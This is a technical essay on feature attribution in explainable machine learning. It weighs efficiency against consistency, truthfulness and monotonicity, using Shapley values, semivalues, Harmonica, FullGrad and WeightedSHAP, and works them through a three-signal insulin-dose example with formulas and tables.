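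Derks, van der Laan and Vasilev explain in *Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors* that the Harsanyi family contains the whole Weber family. Crediting features in a fixed order means giving each set's dividend to the member that comes last in that order. In the order B, A, C, signal A gets the 3 units for A and B. Signal C gets the dividends of every set that contains it, which total 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1. The attributions for A, B and C are then 3, 0 and 1, the same as we get by adding the signals one at a time.

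The choice of rule within these families can change the attributions. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that adds two independent features, X₁ and X₂, and ignores a third, X₃, which is correlated with X₁. The attributions divide up the variation in the model's output over the whole dataset. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value assigns 34% of the variation to X₁, 50% to X₂ and 16% to the ignored X₃. Another efficient rule, proportional marginal effects, assigns 50%, 50% and 0%.

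### What efficiency leaves open

Efficiency is a single equation, so with 30 features, 29 of the attributions can take any value. In the insulin example, the attribution (4, 0, 0) is efficient. It gives the whole dose to signal A and nothing to signal B, although A does nothing on its own and B behaves exactly like A in every combination.

The Weber family excludes this attribution because A adds at most 3 units in any order. The Harsanyi family allows it. If A receives the whole dividend of A and B and the whole dividend of A and C, it has 4. If C receives the dividend of B and C and the full −3, it has 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and B has 0.

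Efficiency also does little to distinguish between the less extreme methods in common use. Sarpong and Commey call additivity "the closest the field has to a universal target", and SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all meet it. Yet Sundararajan and colleagues show that the last two, which pass credit backwards through a neural network, can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input.

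#### Two value functions, two efficient answers

Another gap opens at the choice of value function. Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate it with the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose two inputs each follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation ρ. One value function is the conditional average, which credits x₁ with what it reveals about x₂. It leads to the Shapley value

φ₁ = x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1) + x₁x₂/2

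and the same formula with the features swapped for φ₂. The other value function uses a technique called oblique projection to account for the dependence between the inputs. It gives each feature its own term and half of the product:

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and φ₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂/2

For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where the model returns 5, the formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Conditional average: x₁, x₂ | Total | Oblique projection: x₁, x₂ | Total |
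|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 5 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.75, 0.75 | 4.5 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.35, −0.25 | 4.1 | 3, 2 | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the two methods differ on whether x₂ raised or lowered the output, although both are efficient. Their totals also differ, because the conditional version's attributions sum to the difference between the output and the model's average output, which is ρ. This weakens the accounting argument, since the attributions always add up to the total, but the total depends on what we take the output with no features to be.

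### When features get in each other's way

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that the game-theoretic justification for efficiency does not carry over to many machine-learning models. In game theory, players are assumed to cooperate because they benefit from it, and dividing everything the full group earns makes sense if the full group is the best arrangement for everyone. This reasoning works in convex games, where a player never contributes less by joining a larger group. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when no pair of players ever has a negative interaction, meaning that one player's presence never reduces what the other adds.

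In a convex game, the Shapley value lies in the core, the set of efficient payoffs that give every group at least what it could produce by itself. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) notes that the core can be empty in other games. It is empty in the insulin example, where each pair of signals produces 3 units and all three signals together produce 4. Each pair would have to receive at least 3 units, which adds up to 9 across the three pairs. That sum counts every signal twice, so the three signals would need at least 4.5 units in total, more than the 4 available.

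Redundant features produce negative interactions too. Chang and colleagues give the following function of eight features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Feature 8 alone produces 7 and feature 4 alone produces 4, yet the Shapley value is 2.5 for feature 8 and 3.25 for feature 4. Features 5, 6 and 7 can each produce 6 without feature 8, so they share most of the credit with it. Chang and colleagues think this undervalues feature 8. They blame efficiency, which fixes the total, so more credit for one feature means less for another. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, uses the Shapley formula but ignores negative interactions. It gives 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4.

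They also tested the new method on neural networks. For pictures of a red panda and a sports car, it highlighted the animal's eyes, nose and front paws and the car's wheels and windows, while the estimated Shapley values were more spread out. For a film review that the model classed as negative, the Shapley estimate highlighted "hardly be", while the new method highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The new method's explanations are easier to read, but they match what a person would expect to matter, which may not be what the model based its prediction on. When Chang and colleagues measured how well the highlighted parts of an image supported the model's prediction, KernelSHAP, which satisfies efficiency, sometimes scored better.

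The alternative also gives up the advantages of attributions that add up to the output. In the example with eight features, it assigns a total of 32 to an output of 11. In the insulin example, it gives 1⅓ units each to A and B and 2⅔ to C, a total of 5⅓ units for a dose of 4. Chang and colleagues themselves warn that ignoring negative interactions could misrepresent a feature's influence where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in models that predict a quantity.

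Supporters of efficiency can accept the point about game theory. Features do not decide whether to cooperate, and Il Idrissi and colleagues agree that several game-theoretic concepts may be irrelevant or misleading for explaining models. The case for efficiency is that the attributions add up to the quantity explained, which does not require convexity. Supporters can also defend the low score for feature 8. Removing it from the full set lowers the value by only 1 unit, whereas removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. Feature 8 has the larger effect on its own, so which feature matters more depends on whether they are considered alone or with the others.

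### Leaving the rest to the value function

Il Idrissi and colleagues do not expect efficiency alone to determine which attribution to use. They call the choice of value function the most significant decision and want theory to guide it, since experiments can settle only so much without ground truth. In the example with correlated inputs, they prefer the oblique version because it stays closer to the model's formula.

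The purpose of an explanation can also guide the choice of baseline. For an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features. Those features then get no credit, and the whole difference from the baseline is attributed to features the applicant can change, such as whether they finished high school. The attribution is still efficient, but the comparison is more useful to the applicant.

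Sundararajan and Najmi also try to narrow the choice with further axioms, which they apply to the model instead of to an already chosen value function. One is that attributions should not depend on whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Another is that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, a higher value of that feature must not lower its attribution. Together with efficiency, linearity, symmetry and zero credit for ignored features, these conditions single out the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Replacing the condition about higher values with one about proportional credit gives Integrated Gradients. Such uniqueness claims can be wrong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims for Integrated Gradients.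 They offer four replacements, at least one of which relies on efficiency.

A careful choice of value function deals with the correlated inputs, but it cannot rule out (4, 0, 0). In the insulin example, the value function is already fixed, and the problem is how the attribution divides the total. Supporters of efficiency therefore need a condition on the division itself to exclude (4, 0, 0). Symmetry would reject it, because A and B are interchangeable, but would still allow any attribution that gives A and B equal amounts and C the rest.

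## The case for consistency across removals

Efficiency fixes what the attributions add up to, but people also use attributions to make predictions. The doctor in the insulin example used them to guess the dose without signal C and guessed 1 unit too low. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation should remain accurate when used to answer such what-if questions. They describe a similar case from a film-review classifier, where SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0%, but deleting the word lowered the output by only 6.6%.

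SHAP's weights are correct here by its own definition. A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all orders, and deleting one word from the full review measures only one of those contributions. The complaint is that people treat the weights as a formula rather than as averages. They add up the weights of whichever features are present and expect the sum to predict the model's output.

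This reading has some theoretical support. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, amount to fitting a linear function to the model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they fit and how they measure the error. On this view, a user who picks a method is also choosing the inputs on which the linear function should match the model well.

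Zhang and colleagues consider the 2ⁿ altered versions of an input, each keeping a different subset of its n features. They set aside a stronger requirement, "universal" consistency, under which an explanation could also refer to features the input never had. For example, an explanation of "I am happy" might mention the missing word "very". Their version covers removals from a single input, so two patients can still get different explanations.

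### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot be interpretable, efficient and consistent all at once. "Interpretable" here means that the surrogate g belongs to a set G of functions that we have decided in advance are simple enough to read, such as all weighted sums. The model f is assumed to lie outside G, since otherwise it would need no explanation. The proof takes three steps:

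1. Suppose a method is consistent and interpretable. It then returns the same function g for every input, and g is in G.
2. Suppose the method is also efficient on every input. Then g(x) = f(x) for every x.
3. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function. So f is in G, which contradicts the assumption.

Any two of the three properties can hold together. For example, the network itself is consistent and efficient but unreadable, while Shapley values recalculated for every input are readable and efficient but inconsistent.

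The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't involve features or weights, and it doesn't specify what should count as simple. If G includes products of up to three signals, the conflict disappears because G then contains the insulin model itself, which equals 2C + 3AB + AC + BC − 3ABC, where each letter is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues also imagine an infinitely large and perfectly truthful language model. They say it would be interpretable, efficient and consistent because it could serve as its own explanation, but that conclusion depends on calling such a model interpretable.

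#### Where the explanation has to be exact

The theorem demands efficiency at every set of kept features, whereas Shapley efficiency concerns only the input being explained. With SHAP, the doctor can either keep the weights 1, 1 and 2, which are wrong for three of the eight sets, or recalculate them for each set:

| Signals kept | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
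| Weight of A | 0 | – | – | 1.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| Weight of B | – | 0 | – | 1.5 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight of C | – | – | 2 | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Every total is now correct, but signal A has four different weights. Zhang and colleagues measure inconsistency as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different explanations in use. Using one explanation throughout scores 0, and using a different one for each of the 2ⁿ sets scores n. If absent signals have a weight of 0, the recalculated Shapley values form six different lists, which gives a score of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 out of a possible 3.

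Supporters of efficiency can accept the theorem and keep their position. It guarantees only that a fixed list of Shapley values will be wrong for some partial set of features. This matters to someone who uses the list as a formula, but not to someone who wants to know how 4 units divide among three signals.

#### How large the error is

The theorem does not set a minimum size for the error in a consistent explanation. It applies even to a model that differs from a weighted sum by a thousandth of a unit at a single set.

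Han and colleagues prove a related theorem that gives a minimum size for the error. They define the distance from the model to G as the smallest worst-case error that any simple function in G can achieve. However well a simple explanation fits the model on one collection of inputs, its worst error on some other collection is at least this distance. If the model is in G, the distance is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere.

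For the insulin model and weighted sums, the distance is 0.75 units. Any weighted sum, with or without a constant, satisfies

g(none) + g(A, B) = g(A) + g(B)

because each signal appears once on each side. In the model, the left side is 0 + 3 and the right side is 0 + 0. The errors at these four sets must make up the gap of 3, so at least one of them is 0.75 or more. The function −0.75 + 1.5A + 1.5B + 2.25C achieves this limit, since none of its eight errors exceeds 0.75.

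The errors can be much worse in large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cites earlier results on language models in which SHAP's weights were worse at predicting the output under random removals than a constant guess of the average output.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. It proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative if the trees are known to be shallow. It conjectures that only simple models can have useful local explanations for all inputs. If so, the insulin example is typical, and explanations will be least useful for complex models, which most need explaining.

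### Fitting one formula to all eight sets

No simple function is exact everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues propose choosing one with a small interpretation error, which is the average distance between the function and the model over a chosen collection of removals. The table below shows the sum of squared errors over all eight sets, weighted equally. An "additive" function is a constant plus one weight per signal, and a "pairwise" function can also have a weight for each pair of signals.

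| | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Shapley sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Best additive fit | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Best pairwise fit | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.375 | 2.625 | 2.625 | 2.625 | 4.375 | 1.125 |

The best additive fit is −0.5 + 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C. Each signal's weight is its average marginal contribution when all sets count equally, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. For A, the four contributions are 0, 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.25.

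The fit's squared error is only 0.5 lower than the Shapley sum's, and the fit is now wrong about the patient the doctor is treating, giving 4.25 units when the dose is 4. It gives −0.5 units for a patient with no signals. It also doesn't help with the question that started the argument, because for a patient with only A and B it gives 2 units, the same as the doctor guessed from the Shapley values.

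The best pairwise fit is

−0.375 + 0.75A + 0.75B + 2.75C + 1.5AB − 0.5AC − 0.5BC

It gives 2.625 for A and B, which is much closer to 3, and its total error is less than half that of the additive fit. But it gives 4.375 for the full patient, which is further off than before, so a fit that is better on average can still be worse for the input being explained.

#### The Shapley value as a fit with fixed ends

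The Shapley value is also a best fit, but under an extra condition. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe it as the weighted sum that comes closest to the model across all sets, provided that it is exact for the full set and for the empty set. The error at a set S in between counts with the weight

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. With three features, this equals 1/3 for sets of one and also 1/3 for sets of two, so the six sets in between count equally. We can then find the Shapley values by ordinary least squares. Call the weights a, b and c. To be exact at both ends, the function must have no constant, and a + b + c must equal 4. The six squared errors are

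a² + b² + (c − 2)² + (a + b − 3)² + (a + c − 3)² + (b + c − 3)²

Since a + b = 4 − c, the fourth term equals (1 − c)², and the last two simplify in the same way. Grouping the terms gives

[a² + (1 − a)²] + [b² + (1 − b)²] + [(c − 2)² + (c − 1)²]

Each bracket involves a single weight. Without the condition on the total, the best choices would be a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, which add up to 2.5, or 1.5 less than the required total. All three brackets grow at the same rate as their weights move away from these values, so raising each weight by 0.5 adds the least error. That gives 1, 1 and 2, the Shapley values, with a total squared error of 3.

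On this model, requiring efficiency makes the result worse by 0.5, the difference between 3 and 2.5. The fairest way to state the disagreement is probably that both sides can use one additive function for every set, and efficiency determines the sets for which that function must be exact.

When there are more features, the Shapley weighting also puts the most weight on very small and very large sets. With ten features, the error for a set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as the error for a set of five. The Shapley sum can therefore be far off when about half of the features are missing.

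Tsai and colleagues extend the same idea to interactions. Their index, Faith-Shap, is the best fit with pairs or larger groups that stays exact at both ends. For the insulin model, the pairwise version is

0.5A + 0.5B + 2.5C + 1.5AB − 0.5AC − 0.5BC

The coefficients add up to 4, and the explanation is off by half a unit on each of the six sets in between, for a total squared error of 1.5. It uses the same function for every set, accounts for the whole dose and fits twice as well as the Shapley sum. However, the reader has to take in three more numbers, including a negative one for a pair of signals that both raise the dose.

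### Truthfulness and Harmonica

A readable surrogate that cannot match the whole model can still match the part that readable functions can express. Zhang and colleagues call this truthfulness and regard it as partial efficiency. They want such an explanation to be true, "though it may not encompass the entire truth".

To separate the two parts, they write the model as a sum of products of features, with each feature coded as 1 if kept and −1 if removed. This is the Fourier expansion of the model. With lower-case letters for the new coding, the insulin model becomes

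f = 1.875 + 0.625a + 0.625b + 1.125c + 0.375ab − 0.125ac − 0.125bc − 0.375abc

We calculate a coefficient by multiplying each of the eight outputs by the term's value at that set and averaging the products. For a, we add the outputs of the four sets that contain A, subtract the outputs of the other four and divide by 8, which gives (10 − 5)/8 = 0.625.

The advantage of this form is that deleting terms leaves the best fit with the terms that remain. Deleting the last term gives the best pairwise fit, and deleting all the products gives the best additive fit. The coefficient of a is 0.625 in both, whereas in the 0/1 coding the weight of A fell from 1.25 to 0.75 when the pairs were added. The mean squared error is also easy to calculate, as the sum of the squares of the deleted coefficients.

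Let V be the set of readable functions. The truthful gap of a surrogate g is

T(f, g) = ‖f − g‖² − min ‖f − v‖² over all v in V

where ‖·‖² is the mean square over all sets. It measures how much worse g is than the best readable function, and g is truthful if the gap is 0. The Shapley sum is 2 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c in the new coding, so each of its four coefficients is off by 0.125 and its gap for additive functions is 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625.

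The name "truthful" overstates what this property guarantees. The best additive fit is truthful, even though it assigns a negative dose to a patient with no signals. The property also depends on counting all 2ⁿ removals equally. LIME is not truthful because it weights some removals more than others, but a different function would be truthful under a different weighting.

#### Sparse regression

For a model with many features, nobody can compute all 2ⁿ outputs. Zhang and colleagues use Harmonica, an algorithm originally designed for tuning the settings of machine-learning systems:

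1. Choose the terms that the explanation may use, for example all products of up to three features.
2. Remove features at random many times, and record the model's output each time.
3. Find the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.
4. Return the resulting polynomial as the explanation for every set.

The penalty λ sets small coefficients to 0, which keeps the formula short. Suppose we run Harmonica on all eight insulin sets with pairs allowed and λ = 2. Each coefficient moves 0.125 towards 0, so the terms ac and bc disappear, leaving five terms. The total squared error rises from 1.125 to 2. The shorter explanation is therefore slightly untruthful, because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain.

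Harmonica's guarantee holds when most of the model's variation lies in a few of the permitted terms. The number of model runs Harmonica needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of permitted terms. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption mild because, they argue, no method could give a consistent and meaningful explanation of a model that violates it. In their experiments, Harmonica's interpretation error was up to 31.8 times lower than that of existing methods.

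The number of terms is also a problem. If we divide a picture into 16 regions, an additive explanation has 17 terms including the constant, one with pairs can have 137, and one with triples can have 697. All of these count as interpretable under the theorem once we put them in G, but few people could read the longest one.

#### From eight sets to language models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to much longer inputs, fitting sparse Fourier surrogates to language models with inputs of around 1,000 features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" a positive weight each, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a joint effect of the two words.

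They prefer Fourier coefficients to the dividends of game theory because dividends can amplify noise. The dividend of all three insulin signals adds and subtracts eight outputs. If each output could be off by 0.1, the dividend could be off by 0.8. The corresponding Fourier coefficient averages the same eight outputs, so it could be off by at most 0.1.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs. Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many because it exploits a pattern in the interactions. When a group of features had a large joint effect, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one feature usually had large effects too. ProxySPEX first trains decision trees to imitate the language model, then reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set.

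Two hundred coefficients are a tiny fraction of the possible number, but they are still a lot to read. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow and that better ways of displaying them are needed. A surrogate of this size is useful for computing answers to what-if questions, but it is less clear whether it explains anything to a doctor.

### Allowing more than one explanation

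Zhang and colleagues propose several versions of Harmonica that relax consistency, as a compromise between using a single formula for every set of features and a new one for each set. Harmonica-local samples only removals close to the original input, so it fits better there and worse elsewhere. Harmonica-anchor picks k sets of features at random as anchors and assigns every other set to the nearest anchor. It then fits a separate function to each group, which gives it an inconsistency of log k.

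The insulin model shows how much a second explanation can help. Take the empty set and the full set as anchors. Sets with at most one signal are closer to the empty set, and sets with two or three are closer to the full set. Two additive functions then reproduce all eight outputs:

- With at most one signal, the dose is 2C.
- With at least two signals, the dose is 1 + A + B + C.

The doctor who removes C from the full patient now gets the right answer. The second function gives 4 units with C and 3 without.

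But the explanation of the full patient has changed. Each signal now has a weight of 1, and another unit belongs to no signal. The function is efficient in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, because its output equals the model's. However, the attributions add up to 3, while the difference between the full patient and a patient with no signals is 4, so this explanation does not help a doctor who wants to divide the whole dose among the signals.

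The result also depends on the anchors. If the anchors are {A, B} and {A, B, C}, the groups are the sets without C and the sets with C. The formula 2 + A + B fits the sets with C perfectly, but the sets without C leave a total squared error of 2.25, hardly better than the 2.5 from a single formula.

#### The quantitative trade-off

A further theorem by Zhang and colleagues relates the remaining error to the disagreement between explanations. Divide the sets of kept features into regions, and let gᵢ be the explanation used in region i. I_total is the sum of the errors that the explanations make in their own regions. D_total is the sum of the distances between each gᵢ and one common simple function ḡ. Then

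I_total + D_total ≥ ‖f − g†‖

where g† is the simple function closest to the model. The reason is the triangle inequality. Within a region, the distance from the model to gᵢ plus the distance from gᵢ to ḡ is at least the direct distance from the model to ḡ. Adding up the regions shows that the left side is at least the overall error of ḡ, and no simple function can have a smaller error than g†. (The published proof treats the summed regional errors of g† as equal to its overall error. The sum can be larger, but the bound still holds.)

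For additive explanations of the insulin model, the right side is the square root of 2.5/8, or about 0.56. A single best fit has an error of 0.56 and no disagreement, so it meets the bound exactly. The two functions above have no error, but each is about 0.87 from their average, so D_total is about 1.73, which is about three times the bound.

This result improves on the impossibility theorem because it shows how the size of the conflict depends on the model. If the model is almost additive, the right side is close to 0, and one explanation can be nearly exact everywhere. But the result is only a lower bound, and it doesn't show how quickly the error falls as we allow more explanations.

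Zhang and colleagues use the same two quantities in another algorithm, Harmonica-anchor-constrained, which penalises each explanation for its distance from the average of all the explanations. A small penalty lets the explanations differ, and a very large one forces them back to a single formula. By choosing the penalty, the user decides how much inconsistency to accept for a better fit.

### The same conflict in neural networks

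A similar conflict arises without removing any features. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study networks that are linear in pieces. Their input space divides into regions, and within region i the output is wᵢ·x + bᵢ, with weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, called the bias. They consider two properties:

- **Weak dependence** requires the attribution to depend only on wᵢ and bᵢ, so it stays the same throughout a region.
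- **Completeness** requires that someone who knows the attribution and the input can work out the output. This is looser than efficiency, since the attributions need not add up to the output as long as some rule recovers it.

Weak dependence resembles consistency across removals because both require one explanation to serve for many inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no attribution with one number per input feature can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, their counterpart of efficiency, for all piecewise-linear networks.

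The proof works by counting parameters. With D inputs, the linear function in a region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a bias), but the attribution has only D numbers. So two different linear functions must share the same attribution. Their outputs differ somewhere in the region, and we can't tell from the attribution which one is the model. For instance, if we show only the weight, 2x and 2x + 1 look identical. The argument also requires the attribution to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise an attribution could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits, although people couldn't read the result.

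Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with Integrated Gradients. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| Input | Output | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet x₂ gets more credit than x₁ at the first input, the same at the second and less at the third. The attributions add up because they include changes in the output on the way from the baseline, where x₂ mattered more.

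These numbers may seem sensible to someone who wants to know how the output built up from zero, but they will not to someone who wants to know what would change it now. However, the example does not demonstrate the impossibility, because neither piece has a bias. The weights 3 and 1, which are the same throughout the upper region, are therefore enough to recover the output. The conflict arises only when the biases differ between the input's region and the baseline's, as they generally do in real networks.

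#### Crediting the biases

Since the missing number is the bias, Srinivas and Fleuret propose to give biases credit as well. They consider networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. For such a network,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. They call the two sets of terms together the full gradient. It stays constant within a region, apart from multiplying each input gradient by the input, and it adds up exactly to the output.

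The earlier network, whose output equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1, can be written as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where both 1s are biases. At x = 2 the ReLU unit is off, so the full gradient credits the whole output of 1 to the outer bias, which is part of the network, and gives nothing to the inner bias or to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues used this network to argue that x must get credit.

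The two-function explanation of the insulin model also used a constant to absorb what the features could not explain. Near the full patient, the dose was 1 + A + B + C, where the 1 was a bias. Such a constant makes a locally stable formula exact, but a user who asked how much each feature contributed gets an answer that leaves out part of the output.

The full gradient also has a number for every bias in the network, far too many to look at. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the terms into a single picture, called FullGrad, by adding the bias terms of the convolutional layers to the pixels they belong to. They acknowledge that the impossibility result applies again, because FullGrad has one number per pixel.

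When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new classifier on what was left, FullGrad's choices reduced the classifier's accuracy most. But both tests measure how well a method finds important pixels regardless of sign, which suits FullGrad because it uses absolute values. A version that kept the signs did worse on these tests but much better on a task that required turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the sign matters. They advise users to choose how to combine the terms according to the application.

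## The case for dropping efficiency and keeping monotonicity

Many people who use attributions never add them up. A doctor deciding which test to repeat first, or an analyst who reads only the top few bars of a chart, mainly needs the features in the right order. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) points out that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. For example, doubling the insulin attributions from 1, 1 and 2 to 2, 2 and 4 does not change how the signals rank.

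A ranking does not need efficiency, but dropping efficiency does not by itself improve the ranking. Doubling every Shapley value, for example, breaks efficiency and leaves the order unchanged. Dropping efficiency helps only if some method that it rules out orders features better. Such a method should still be monotone, since a ranking is hard to trust if a feature can drop when the model comes to rely on it more.

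### Semivalues

The usual candidates are semivalues, which average a feature's marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but with other weights. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, require the weights to be non-negative, to add up to 1 and to depend only on the size of the set that the feature joins. (The "efficiency" in their title is statistical, meaning a small error for a given number of model runs.) As a formula,

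φᵢ = w₁Δ₁(i) + w₂Δ₂(i) + … + wₙΔₙ(i)

where Δⱼ(i) is feature i's average marginal contribution to sets of j − 1 other features, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. In the insulin example, the averages are:

| Signals already present | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Δ₁) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One (Δ₂) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Two (Δ₃) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each semivalue mixes these three rows in its own proportions:

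| Semivalue | Weights on the three rows | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 3.83 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 4.17 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Last contribution only | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

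The two Beta rows belong to the Beta Shapley family. Raising the first parameter moves weight towards small sets, raising the second moves it towards large ones, and Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value.

The Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best additive fit when every set counts equally. The middle sizes get more total weight because there are more sets of those sizes. Each value is also the difference between the average dose with a signal and the average dose without it. For signal A, the average is 2.5 units across the four sets that include it and 1.25 units across the four that don't, so its Banzhaf value is 1.25.

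#### Why all of them are monotone

Semivalues, like the Shapley value, are monotone because they average marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights. Negative weights can break monotonicity. The appendix to *WeightedSHAP* defines semivalues by three axioms (linearity, symmetry and a null-player rule). With two features, the formula 2Δ₁ − Δ₂ satisfies all three, yet a feature's score falls when its second contribution, Δ₂, rises. The definition by Liu and colleagues excludes such cases.

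The null-player rule in that appendix is stronger than the usual one, which covers only features that add nothing. It gives exactly c to any feature that adds the same amount c to every set. This keeps semivalues in the model's units and rules out doubling them all. A property other than efficiency can therefore fix the scale, although efficiency is the one that makes the attributions add up to the dose.

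#### Why only the Shapley value is efficient

If a model returns 1 when at least k of its n features are present, and 0 otherwise, a feature changes the output only when it joins exactly k − 1 others. Δₖ is therefore 1 and every other average is 0, so each feature gets wₖ and together they get n × wₖ. Efficiency requires a total of 1, so wₖ must be 1/n. This holds for every k from 1 to n, so the weights must all be equal, which gives the Shapley value.

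This argument reaches the same conclusion as Young's theorem in a different way. It also shows that if we require efficiency, so that the attributions sum to the right total for every model, we can't choose which set sizes matter.

### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou want the freedom to weight set sizes differently because some sizes are more informative about a prediction than others, and some are harder to estimate. Their method, WeightedSHAP, chooses the weights so that a few top-ranked features are enough to recover the model's prediction.

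They measure this by adding features in order of the absolute size of their attributions. At each step they compute the model's average prediction given the features added so far, and take its distance from the actual prediction. The sum of these distances is the recovery error, and lower is better. In the insulin example, the order C, A, B gives outputs of 2, 3 and 4, so the distances from the full dose are 2, 1 and 0 and the error is 3. The order A, B, C gives outputs of 0, 3 and 4, so the error is 5.

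#### Two features

Kwon and Zou first show that the Shapley value can choose the wrong order in very simple models. One of theirs is f = 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.6. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5. The formulas for this model give:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction if only this feature is known | 2.1 | −3.8 |
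| Distance from the prediction of −0.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value | 2.7 | −3.2 |

Knowing x₁ alone gets closer to the prediction than knowing x₂ alone, but the Shapley value ranks x₂ first. This is a mistake according to the recovery measure. A user might not agree, because x₁ alone suggests a positive prediction when the actual one is negative.

The comparison also favours one semivalue from the start. With two features, the distance that remains when only x₁ is known equals the size of x₂'s last contribution, so ranking by last contributions always gives the lowest possible error. The example shows that the Shapley value does not optimise this measure, which it was not designed to do.

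#### A hundred features

With more features, last contributions are no longer certain to win. Kwon and Zou simulated 100 equally correlated features, of which only the first 20 had a direct effect on the outcome, and trained a linear model on them. With a correlation of 0.6, they found:

| | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last contribution only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
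| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The last contribution is the most informative about the prediction but the hardest to estimate. The Shapley value is the easiest of the three to estimate, but it averages the last contribution with less useful ones. WeightedSHAP roughly halves the recovery error of both.

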